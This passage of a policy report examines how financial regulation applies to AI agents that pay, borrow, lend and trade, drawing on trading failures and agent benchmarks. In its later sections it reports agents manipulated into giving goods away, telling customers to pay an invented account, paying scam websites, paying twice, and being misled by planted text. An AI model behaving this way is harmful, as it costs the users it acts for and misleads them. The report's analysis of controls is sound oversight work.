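Ana's agent might also borrow without her noticing. At the airline's checkout, it could split the $1,150 ticket into four interest-free payments of $287.50. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a company offering credit without a finance charge is generally a creditor only if the written agreement has more than four instalments. The lender would therefore not have to give Ana the usual disclosures for this plan, but it would for an interest-free plan with six payments. An agent that compares only prices would treat the two plans as the same.

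Paying with an existing credit card is simpler, because the card issuer is already the creditor and has made its disclosures. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents alongside its trading product.

Even when the Act requires a lender to make disclosures, it doesn't specify whether giving them to an AI agent counts as giving them to the consumer. Lenders must disclose the annual percentage rate so that a person can decide whether a loan is worth it. A lender that knows it is dealing with an agent should send the figures to Ana herself and wait for her reply, at least until a court or the CFPB rules otherwise.

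European law comes closer to requiring this. The new directive bans lending to a consumer without her prior request and explicit agreement, and a lender can't infer her agreement from a pre-ticked box. Ana asked her agent for a plane ticket, not a loan, so she could argue that she never agreed to borrow. She also has 14 days to withdraw from the credit agreement without giving a reason, but withdrawing wouldn't cancel the ticket. British borrowers have a similar right for most regulated loans, while American law has no general equivalent for unsecured borrowing.

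Interest-free instalment plans were largely unregulated in the UK until new rules took effect on 15 July 2026. In April, Lewis Silkin's *FCA Perimeter Report 2026* (2026) listed them among the products about to come under FCA oversight. Shops that offer these plans at the checkout mostly don't need permission as credit brokers. An agent provider can't assume the same exemption applies to it, because it is not the shop.

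Finally, the agent could lend Ana's money instead of borrowing for her. Suppose it lends her $10,000 to strangers at interest, in 40 loans of $250. If the borrowers are consumers and owe the money directly to her, Ana may become a creditor under the Truth in Lending Act, because she has made more than 25 such loans in a year. She would then have to give each borrower disclosures, and she might need a state licence. Ana would avoid this if a platform made the loans itself and sold her a share, although the share might be a security.

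Under ECOA, she would also have to explain refusals. The reasons must describe the factors the creditor actually considered, but an AI model can produce a fluent explanation unrelated to its decision. An agent that lends should therefore apply a scoring method whose factors someone can check, and use the language model only to write the refusal letter.

### Does the licence follow the service?

US and European regulators mostly base licensing requirements on the service a company provides, whatever technology it uses. This is fair to competitors, since an unsuitable fund causes the same loss whether a human adviser or an AI agent recommends it. The FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing frameworks.

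A general-purpose assistant can provide several services in one conversation. *Does agentic AI count as regulated advice?*, by Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, gives the example of a user who wants a better return on savings but needs the money next year. The agent might analyse her finances, compare accounts, recommend one, apply for it and then keep looking for a better one. If she asked about investments instead, the conversation could move from personal advice to arranging deals and then to portfolio management. The provider may not know in advance which users' conversations will go that far.

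The FCA currently holds that people who use general-purpose AI models are not receiving regulated financial advice. Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* The wording of the law partly supports him, because the wider British definition of advice applies to companies without a licence and doesn't require a personal recommendation. The FCA's best answer is probably that a company offering a general assistant is not giving investment advice by way of business, though that becomes less convincing as the company adds financial features.

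Consumers don't seem to notice when financial help falls outside the FCA's boundary. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that about 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. The review calls what these tools provide "advice-like support", meaning personalised help that would count as regulated advice if it came within the boundary.

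Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. If every personalised answer required a licence, AI companies might instruct their models to refuse financial questions, and many people would go back to having no help. Since April the FCA has let authorised firms offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. Targeted support is a useful middle category, but an AI company must still get authorised to offer it, and its model would have to avoid tailoring its answers to one person.

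Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) says the review still found regulation by activity broadly sound. The review recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose models within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* adds that the examination should cover how people use these models for savings, investments and pensions. The FCA could then revise its guidance, ask the government to change the law or keep the regulatory boundary as it is.

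The view that licensing should follow the service is right about agents that act. A model may recommend an investment without its provider intending it to, but it can buy shares only if the provider has deliberately connected it to a broker. The provider can get a licence first or limit the agent to investments the user chooses. The same applies to an agent that submits loan applications.

The drift argument is stronger for assistants that only talk. If a single answer could trigger the licence requirement, it would cover every general-purpose model, because a determined user can get a share tip from almost any of them. Regulators would do better to look at how the company designs and sells the product. A company that advertises help with investing, asks for access to customers' portfolios or takes commission from fund managers has chosen to enter the advice business. A company that does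 none of these could have lighter duties, such as testing how often its model recommends particular products and telling users that they have no right to compensation if the advice is bad.

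## What algorithmic trading rules show

Traders on stock exchanges let software send orders without human approval long before AI agents existed. Regulators have written detailed rules for that software and fined firms whose systems went wrong, so algorithmic trading is the nearest tested precedent for AI agents that make payments. In two especially well-documented failures, a Knight Capital program kept trading after it had filled its orders, and a Citigroup program correctly carried out a mistaken order.

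### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Two years later, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.
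2. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

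In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unexplained trades piled up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to anything that could stop orders. Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

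The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under its market access rule.

### Citigroup, May 2022

A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed the amount into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls stopped most of the basket.

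| Stage | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Two hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped part of the basket | $248 billion |
| Entry to the trading system | Further controls blocked seven orders | About $7 billion |
| Execution | Four controls suspended 242 orders while the algorithm was working through them | $163 billion |
| Market | The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

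The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after entering them. By then, an index of European shares outside the UK had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The controls that relied on people did much worse than the automatic blocks. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could override the softer ones without scrolling down. A final confirmation screen then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A team covering for absent colleagues did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it received, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

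The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) found that Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on a basket's total value. Such a limit would have stopped the entire order, and the New York desk had used one since 2013. The authority, the Bank of England's supervisor for large financial firms, had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls in the preceding years. It fined the firm £33.9 million in its first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). The FCA fined it another £27.8 million.

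The algorithm was also spreading the sales over the whole day, so it had sold only a small part of the basket when the trader noticed. Knight's program, by contrast, sent its orders as fast as it could. A short delay on unusually large payments could similarly give an agent's user time to notice a mistake.

### The American rule makes the broker check

Only an exchange's members, mostly brokers, can send it orders. Some brokers used to let customers trade under the broker's identity without checking their orders first, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) ended this by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It covers orders from customers as well as the broker's own trading. A broker must:

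- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- have procedures for complying with the other rules that apply to its trading;
- describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, with the chief executive certifying that they comply.

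The broker must generally manage these controls itself. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that the broker can pass some regulatory checks to a customer only if that customer is also a broker, is better placed to make the checks and isn't trading for its own account.

The rule applies whether a person, a fixed program or an AI model chose the trade. If Ana's agent picks shares and her order goes to an exchange, the broker that sends the order must check it. The rule places no duties on the agent provider or the company that made the model, so it works even if the broker knows nothing about either.

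### Europe also regulates the firm that trades

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, has applied since 2018. It covers investment firms that use trading algorithms or give clients direct access to an exchange. Algorithmic trading means that a computer decides such things as whether to trade, when, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. An AI agent that trades for an investment firm's clients fits this definition.

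The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard, sets out what the firm must do at each stage:

- **Before use:** test the algorithm outside the live market, have a designated person approve it, and introduce it within preset limits.
- **Before each order:** check its price, value and volume, and limit how many messages the system can send.
- **During trading:** monitor activity in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem.
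- **In an emergency:** use a kill function to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately.
- **Every year:** assess its own systems and controls, and stress-test them.

The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order so that it can cancel the right ones. A kill function doesn't undo completed trades. Stopping Knight's orders after five minutes could have cut its losses, but Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought by then.

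Exchanges provide a second check that can stop one firm's failure from reaching the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to have their own controls before and after trades, and arrangements to suspend a member's access.

Buying an algorithm from another company doesn't transfer these duties. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national regulators on supervising algorithmic trading. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing confirms that an investment firm stays "fully and solely responsible" under these rules when it uses someone else's algorithm. ESMA was also concerned that some firms don't realise that the systems they buy contain algorithms.

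### Regulation AT, the plan that failed

The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, tried to go further. In 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, which would have required controls at the trading firm, at the broker that clears its trades and at the exchange. Firms with direct electronic access to a futures exchange would have had to register even if they traded only their own money. They would also have had to keep their source code available for the CFTC to inspect without a subpoena.

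Trading firms objected most strongly to the source code requirement. Their code is often their most valuable secret, and a leak from a government agency could have made it worthless. The CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016 by dropping one layer of controls, exempting firms that traded less, and requiring its staff to get the commissioners' approval before asking for code. This didn't satisfy the critics, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020.

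The CFTC replaced Regulation AT with three principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must put every electronic order through risk controls before it trades, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Each exchange can choose how to comply.

The CFTC therefore ended up regulating the brokers and exchanges that orders pass through, as the SEC had done for shares. This is practical because there are far fewer of them than algorithms, and they already have licences, capital and supervisors. They can also enforce a size limit without understanding the code behind an order. But they see only the order, and the developer who could correct a fault in the code may have no duty to do so.

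### India registers the algorithms too

India's securities regulator, SEBI, combines both approaches. Its *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) covers algorithms that small investors use through their brokers. Brokers and software vendors asked for more time, so the rules did not apply to every broker until 1 April 2026 (SEBI, September 2025).

Under the rules of SEBI, India's securities regulator, a company that offers a trading algorithm through a broker's connection is the broker's agent. The broker is the principal and must handle customers' complaints. The stock exchange must approve each algorithm and give it an identifier, which the broker attaches to every order the algorithm places. If something goes wrong, the exchange can use a kill switch to stop that algorithm without stopping others. SEBI doesn't regulate the algorithm's provider directly, but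 the provider must be on the exchange's approved list.

The National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) adds that a provider's algorithms must run on the broker's servers. Algorithms may not place market orders, which accept whatever price is available. The exchange treats every order that a customer sends through a software connection as algorithmic. Customers who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they send more than ten orders a second, and they can share a registered algorithm only with close family.

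SEBI has stricter rules for a "black box" algorithm, whose logic the user can't see or reproduce. Its provider must register as a research analyst and write a detailed report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the algorithm counts as new and must be registered again. An AI agent that picks shares would probably be a black box, and a provider that switched to a newer language model might have to register the agent again. That could discourage even changes that improve safety.

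*A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025), by the large Indian broker Zerodha, describes brokers as fully liable for all algorithmic orders. Zerodha lets AI assistants such as Claude connect to a customer's account, but only to read it. Liability for every order gives a broker a motive to be cautious, though Zerodha doesn't say that this is the reason for the restriction.

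SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in August 2026 that regulated firms remain responsible for the AI tools they use, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) reports that he has since promised guidelines that would keep critical decisions under human supervision. If choosing a share counts as a critical decision, the guidelines could rule out agents that trade without human approval.

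| Rules | Who has the main duties | Who must approve the algorithm | Duties of an outside developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares (Rule 15c3-5) | The broker with access to the exchange | Nobody outside the broker | None |
| US futures (2020 principles) | The exchange | Nobody | None |
| EU (Article 17) | The trading firm, with further duties for the exchange | The trading firm itself | None directly |
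| India (2025 rules) | The broker and the exchange | The exchange, except for slower algorithms that customers write | Joining an approved list, and registering as an analyst for black boxes |

### Have the rules reduced errors?

The evidence is thin. Knight's failure came a year after the market access rule took effect, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't review its controls more widely. Citigroup's error came more than four years after the EU standard took effect, and after its regulator had warned the firm.

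The Citigroup case is the best evidence that hard limits work, because the regulators recorded how much each control stopped. The blocks kept $255 billion of orders from reaching the algorithm. That figure overstates the losses they prevented, and nobody knows how much would have been sold before the trader noticed. But the trader had already clicked past every warning, and no monitoring team had intervened.

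A rule that made every order more expensive might drive away traders who compete by constantly updating their prices, and other investors could then get worse prices. Similarly, a charge on every agent payment could discourage useful small purchases without preventing many mistaken ones. Limits that stop only unusual orders mostly avoid this problem.

No study seems to have counted erroneous orders before and after any of these rules took effect. Firms rarely publish the orders they block, so outsiders see only the errors that get through. After the 2022 crash, ESMA and national regulators jointly reviewed firms' pre-trade controls, according to Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. A similar review could count blocked orders. India's rules have applied in full for only eight months, too short a time to judge them.

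### Payments have several gateways

An order for listed shares usually has to go through a broker, but Ana's agent could pay by card, bank transfer, prepaid balance or stablecoin. Banks and card networks resemble brokers in the most important respect, because they see each card payment before it goes through and can decline it. They could apply size limits and look for duplicates without knowing how the agent works, and many already do this to catch fraud.

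A self-custody wallet has no comparable gateway. A facilitator may submit an x402 payment to the blockchain, but the agent's owner could use another facilitator or submit the payment directly. The nearest equivalent is a spending limit that the owner has to set up in the wallet's code. Strict rules for banks could push some agents towards wallets where nobody checks their transactions.

Using several payment methods also weakens limits on total spending. The market access rule requires a broker to add up everything a customer does through that broker. If Ana's agent can spend $400 by card, $400 from a prepaid balance and $400 in stablecoins, it could spend $1,200 on flights without exceeding any single limit. The agent provider might be the only company that sees all three payments, so a rule for banks alone would not be enough, and the provider would also need to enforce an overall limit.

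### A gateway can't see what the user wanted

A broker's computer can flag a $444 billion basket as a mistake by its size, but Ana's bank can't flag a mistaken $1,150 plane ticket that way, because many customers buy tickets at that price. Gateway limits are good for catching absurd payments and runaway software. If Ana's agent bought the same seat 40 times because it never registered the first purchase, a check for duplicates could stop it after one or two. The check would need adjusting for agents that legitimately buy the same data all day.

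To catch the error in version (a), the bank would need a control like the one Knight lacked, which compares what leaves the system with what entered it. For an agent, that means comparing the payment with the user's instruction. A signed mandate makes this possible if the agent recorded the instruction correctly and the bank or wallet provider receives the mandate. A computer can easily check a price against the $400 limit, but it can't easily check whether a booking meets a request for "a convenient flight".

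Tests also have to cover the whole chain of systems that handle a transaction. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. An agent's payment may pass through the provider, a wallet company, a payment processor and a bank. Each company's software could pass its own tests and still mishandle data from another company.

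### Consumers need harder limits and someone to pay

Knight and Citigroup lost their own money, which gave them a strong reason to improve. Knight's trading loss was almost 40 times its SEC penalty. Ana's bank usually loses nothing in version (a) under US debit card rules, so a duty to check agents' payments would need a penalty or a refund obligation to back it. The trading rules do little for Ana because they exist mainly to protect markets and keep brokers solvent. They don't compensate a customer whose algorithm buys the wrong share at a normal price.

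The Citigroup case also shows the danger of relying on approval screens. The trader handled large orders every day and still confirmed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Ana is more likely to approve a ticket that costs almost three times her limit, particularly if her agent asks her about every small purchase. A hard cap that she sets once and can't dismiss with a click would protect her better.

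### Agents that don't repeat themselves

Language models can respond differently to the same instruction, so testing them before launch is less informative. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that existing controls on financial models assume a fixed algorithm that a firm can validate once. They propose continuous oversight instead, with safeguards built into each model and further layers of oversight run by the firm, its regulator and independent auditors. The paper includes a case study of market manipulation but no evidence from real firms that the design would reduce losses.

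EU rules partly address this by requiring new tests after a material change. But a provider may adjust its model, instructions and data sources many times without any single change looking important. According to Linklaters, ESMA expects firms to manage the risk that small, untested changes add up to a material one. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* points out that the EU's algorithmic trading rules don't mention AI. ESMA nevertheless expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments, though its briefing is not binding.

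AI agents do differ from older algorithms, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Nobody at Knight predicted what its program would do, even though the program was completely predictable in principle. A $400 cap stops a $1,150 payment whether the cause is an old counter or a language model's odd reading of a sentence. Singh accepts that an AI trading agent's possible failures are harder to list in advance than a fixed algorithm's, which is a good reason to limit outcomes instead of trying to foresee every cause.

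Testing is still worthwhile, but it has to measure how often an agent fails. A provider could give its agent the same flight request 10,000 times, with different web pages, and count the purchases that break the instruction. A failure rate of one in a thousand would mean 1,000 bad purchases for every million requests. The provider should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

India's order tagging may be the easiest measure to copy. If every payment carried an identifier for the agent's provider and software version, a card network could suspend one faulty version without blocking every agent. Visa's protocol already identifies agents to shops, so part of the system exists. A suspension would stop payments that users need to make, such as rent or an insurance premium, so the network should warn users immediately and let them pay manually.

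## Does the legal category decide the safety duties?

If Ana's agent buys shares, her broker has to check each order for obvious mistakes before it reaches the exchange, but no American financial rule requires anyone to make a similar check when the agent buys a flight.

Suppose Ana lets an agent control $10,000. The law could treat this arrangement in six ways, depending on who runs the agent and what it does with the money. If the agent runs on her laptop and spends from her own wallet, it is unlicensed software. A provider that holds her balance and pays shops from it is probably a money transmitter in the US or a payment institution in the EU. A provider that invests the money at its own discretion is an adviser. A European investment firm that lets the agent trade on an exchange is an algorithmic trader. A bank could also offer the agent as one of its tools.

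The agent could make the same mistakes in all six cases, but the duties differ widely. The table leaves out contract law and general consumer law, which can apply to any of the six.

| Duty | Unlicensed software | US money transmitter | EU payment institution | US discretionary adviser | EU algorithmic trader | US bank's own tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | No | No specific rule | Yes, for its computer systems | No specific rule | Yes, for the algorithm | Examiners may ask |
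| Spending limits | No | No | If agreed with the customer | Must follow any the client sets | Yes, on each order | No general rule |
| Stop control | No | For sanctioned payments | Customer can block the card or login | No specific rule | Yes | Examiners may ask |
| Live monitoring | No | For financial crime, not always live | For fraud | Of the portfolio, not live | Yes | For financial crime; examiners may ask for more |
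| Records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Data breaches | Suspicious payments and large data breaches | Major computer incidents | Data breaches | Major computer incidents | Serious computer incidents, within 36 hours |
| Capital | No | $100,000 or more under the model state act | €125,000, or €350,000 for e-money | No federal minimum | €75,000 or more | Yes, under bank rules |
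| Protected customer money | No | Safe assets equal to what it owes | Yes | A bank or broker usually holds it | Yes, if it holds any | Deposit insurance up to $250,000 |
| Refunds | No specific rule | Unauthorised transfers, for most consumer balances | Unauthorised payments | Only through a legal claim | Only through a legal claim | Unauthorised transfers |

A money transmitter must keep safe assets to match Ana's $10,000 but has no specific duty to test the agent that spends the money. An algorithmic trader must test its software and be able to stop it, but doesn't owe her an automatic refund if the software buys the wrong share at a normal price. She is therefore safest with a bank if the company fails, but with a trading firm if the agent runs out of control.

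### Duties that no category imposes

Some of the most useful duties for Ana are missing from every column:

- **Matching:** no firm has to compare each payment with the user's original instruction before the money leaves. An adviser must follow its client's instructions, but it can choose how to check.
- **Mistake reports:** a firm may have to report a stolen database within hours, but not that its agent has bought 5,000 wrong tickets.
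- **Failure rates:** no provider has to tell customers how often its agent breaks instructions, or whether a new model has made this better or worse.
- **Total spending:** no firm has to add up what an agent spends across cards, balances and wallets at different companies.
- **Refunds for broken instructions:** refund rules mostly depend on whether the law treats the payment as authorised, not on whether the agent did what the user asked.

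### European rules that cover several categories

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment institutions, investment firms, crypto companies and most other licensed financial firms since January 2025. A firm must generally test the systems behind its important services every year and plan how to continue if one fails. It must also tell its regulator about a major incident within 24 hours of learning of it. If a firm rents its agent from an AI company, the contract must cover security, access to information and how the firm can leave.

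DORA covers breakdowns better than bad decisions. An outage that blocks thousands of payments could be a major incident. An agent that works normally but buys Ana the wrong ticket probably isn't an incident at all, because DORA defines an incident by harm to the security of the firm's systems. Planted text is harder to classify, since a stranger has interfered with what the system does.

In the UK, the Consumer Duty comes closer to covering bad decisions. It applies to payment firms as well as banks and investment firms. Albu notes that firms must avoid foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need, and support their financial objectives. If a firm's records show that its agent often buys non-refundable tickets for people who asked for refundable ones, the firm can foresee the harm and has to act, even though no rule mentions tickets. But Ana can't sue the firm for breaching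 the Duty. She would have to complain to the ombudsman or hope that the FCA acts.

British rules also let the FCA fine a senior manager personally if a firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. This regime covers banks, insurers and investment firms, but generally not payment and e-money firms. The same faulty agent could therefore lead to a personal fine for a bank executive but not for the head of a payment company.

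The EU AI Act classifies systems by use. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not payments or trading. Once the high-risk duties apply, the maker of a credit-scoring system will have to manage its risks, build in logging and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. The maker of an agent that can spend $10,000 will have none of these duties under the list. Legislators were mainly worried about people losing access to credit and insurance, and existing statutes already covered trading, but neither reason explains well why shopping agents were left out.

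### A shop that sold below cost

Experiments give some idea of which duties would help. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system.

The agent lost money. Staff talked it into giving discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

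Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and better tools. The shop agent could see what each item had cost, and Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Weeks with a loss became rare. The agent still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person was involved in every purchase.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the executive may even have held the business back. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Both were ready to lock in a price for onions months ahead, in a contract that a 1958 US law prohibits, until an employee told them about the law.

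The shop did worse among strangers. A Wall Street Journal reporter whose newsroom tested it recalls, in an article carried by To Vima, that within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy.

These stories come from one shop, with customers who were trying to make it fail, and the models are now old. Still, they suggest that a rule requiring "oversight" would achieve little if a company could satisfy it with a second copy of the same model.

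### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested buying agents in a market that Microsoft simulated. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements. The researchers measured the value customers got from their purchases, minus the price they paid.

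The best models came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models favoured the first business to make an offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its prices. Models differed much more in how they handled dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt to mislead it, while some weaker models sent all their payments to the dishonest business in certain tests. Some of these problems may no longer affect newer models, and real shops don't all reply through agents.

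### Duplicate payments and scam websites

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) is a more recent test with real stablecoins, in which 12 models each attempted 80 payment tasks. The agents bought data from simulated sellers on a small budget and had to submit an expense report. They failed 175 of the 960 runs, or 18%. The main fault was paying twice in 55 of the failed runs and paying more than the listed price in another 55.

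Results depended heavily on the model. The best three, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, failed only one task each and never overspent or paid wrongly. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers and similar traps, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it already had, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A provider could switch from one of these models to another without changing its legal category.

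The scoring is strict. In one task, a seller asked for another $0.001 for a document the agent had already paid for. Sonnet paid and failed, while Opus passed by refusing and buying the document elsewhere for $0.010, which cost its client more. Paying a dishonest seller again is still a bad habit for an agent with $10,000, but the failure rate doesn't show how much money users would lose. Each model also tried each task only once, and the researchers' company runs the service that connected the agents to the models.

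The benchmark also measured a cost that a spending limit may not cover. On a separate set of research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent per question on data, while running the model cost $2.20. If Ana pays for computing by use, she could keep her agent's purchases within a tight budget and still get a large computing bill.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied fraud aimed at people instead of software in *ScamWorld*. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, each with a visible warning sign, and gave agents ordinary tasks to complete on them. Six models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, fell for the scam in 11% to 35% of tasks. The models made payments more readily than they gave away passwords or wallet details. One agent sent a $150 rental deposit to a private owner, even though the website said the money would not count towards the rent.

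When the researchers asked the models directly whether a website was a scam, the models recognised 88% to 100% of the fraudulent ones. During a task, however, some agents noticed suspicious terms and paid anyway, sometimes because they took the user's request as permission to accept any terms on the website. Banks make a similar argument when they treat handing over a card as permission for every payment that follows. A one-sentence warning made agents safer, but they completed fewer tasks on legitimate websites.

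Other studies support this. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice altered prices and proceeded to checkout. Louck, Dvir and Stulman found in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) that product text could mislead shopping agents even when every payment signature was valid.

### Which duties would have caught these failures?

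| Failure | How often | Control most likely to catch it | Who has a duty like this now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying again for the same data | 52 of 108 requests | Check for duplicates | Brokers and algorithmic traders |
| Paying above the listed price | 60 of 343 quotes | Price check | Brokers and algorithmic traders |
| Paying a scam website | 11% to 35% of tasks, depending on the model | Fraud monitoring and a separate check before payment | Banks and payment firms, in part |
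| Taking the first offer | 60% to 100% of choices | Duty to look for the best deal | Brokers and advisers, for investments |
| Selling below cost | Repeatedly | Minimum price that the agent can't change | Nobody, for an ordinary shop |
| Directing customers to an invented account | For a time | Check that the account exists and matches the name | British and many EU banks, for transfers |
| Preparing an illegal contract | Once | Human approval for new types of contract | Licensed firms, under their general compliance duties |

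Duplicate payments and excessive prices were the main fault in 63% of the failed runs that Chen and colleagues recorded. They recommend comparing each charge with past receipts and listed prices before any payment, and ordinary code can catch both errors this way. Only the trading rules require anything similar. A total spending limit would have missed many of these errors, because the agent was still within its budget when it paid twice.

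Capital and protected customer money matter when Ana wants her money back from a company that may be insolvent, but they would not have prevented any of the failures in the table. Testing before use would have exposed most of them, since the researchers found them by testing, but a test only helps if the provider then fixes the agent or limits what it can do.

The scam results suggest that the provider could add an inexpensive check by having a separate model judge the website before each payment to a new seller, without trying to complete the purchase. In the direct test, the six models wrongly called up to 9% of legitimate websites scams, so the provider might ask Ana for approval when a site is flagged instead of refusing the payment outright.

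### Grading by consequence

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, has suggested starting from what could go wrong rather than from the type of technology. On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use "super intelligence", which has been US agencies' term for AI in general since an executive order that September.

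The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse become more serious. The OCC gives the example of a simple program that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Sixteen topics for examiners fall under six pillars. For a bank whose agent manages Ana's $10,000, the pillars could work like this:

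- **Purpose:** the bank writes down what the agent may do, such as pay bills but not buy crypto.
- **Risk:** it works out what happens if the agent pays the wrong person or empties the account.
- **Control:** it sets limits, protects the agent's login and decides which payments need a person's approval.
- **Oversight:** it names an executive who is responsible and has staff watch the results.
- **Resilience:** it can suspend the agent, still pay Ana's bills and correct the damage.
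- **Assurance:** it tests the controls, keeps evidence and has someone independent review them.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors a bank may consider when it grades a use of AI. A bank can often recover a mistaken card payment, but probably not a crypto transfer like the one in which an agent sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

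Another factor is the transfer of agency, meaning how much of the decision the bank has handed to the software. Mao and colleagues offer a scale that could help measure this. At the lowest level, an agent only gives advice. At the next, it carries out types of transactions that a person has approved in advance. Above that, it makes a wide range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review. At the highest level, people set only the goals and general constraints.

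The framework also distinguishes two forms of human oversight, having a person approve an action before it happens and having one watch who can step in. Watching is much weaker protection when an agent can make hundreds of payments in a minute, especially if nobody can reverse them.

### How much force the framework has

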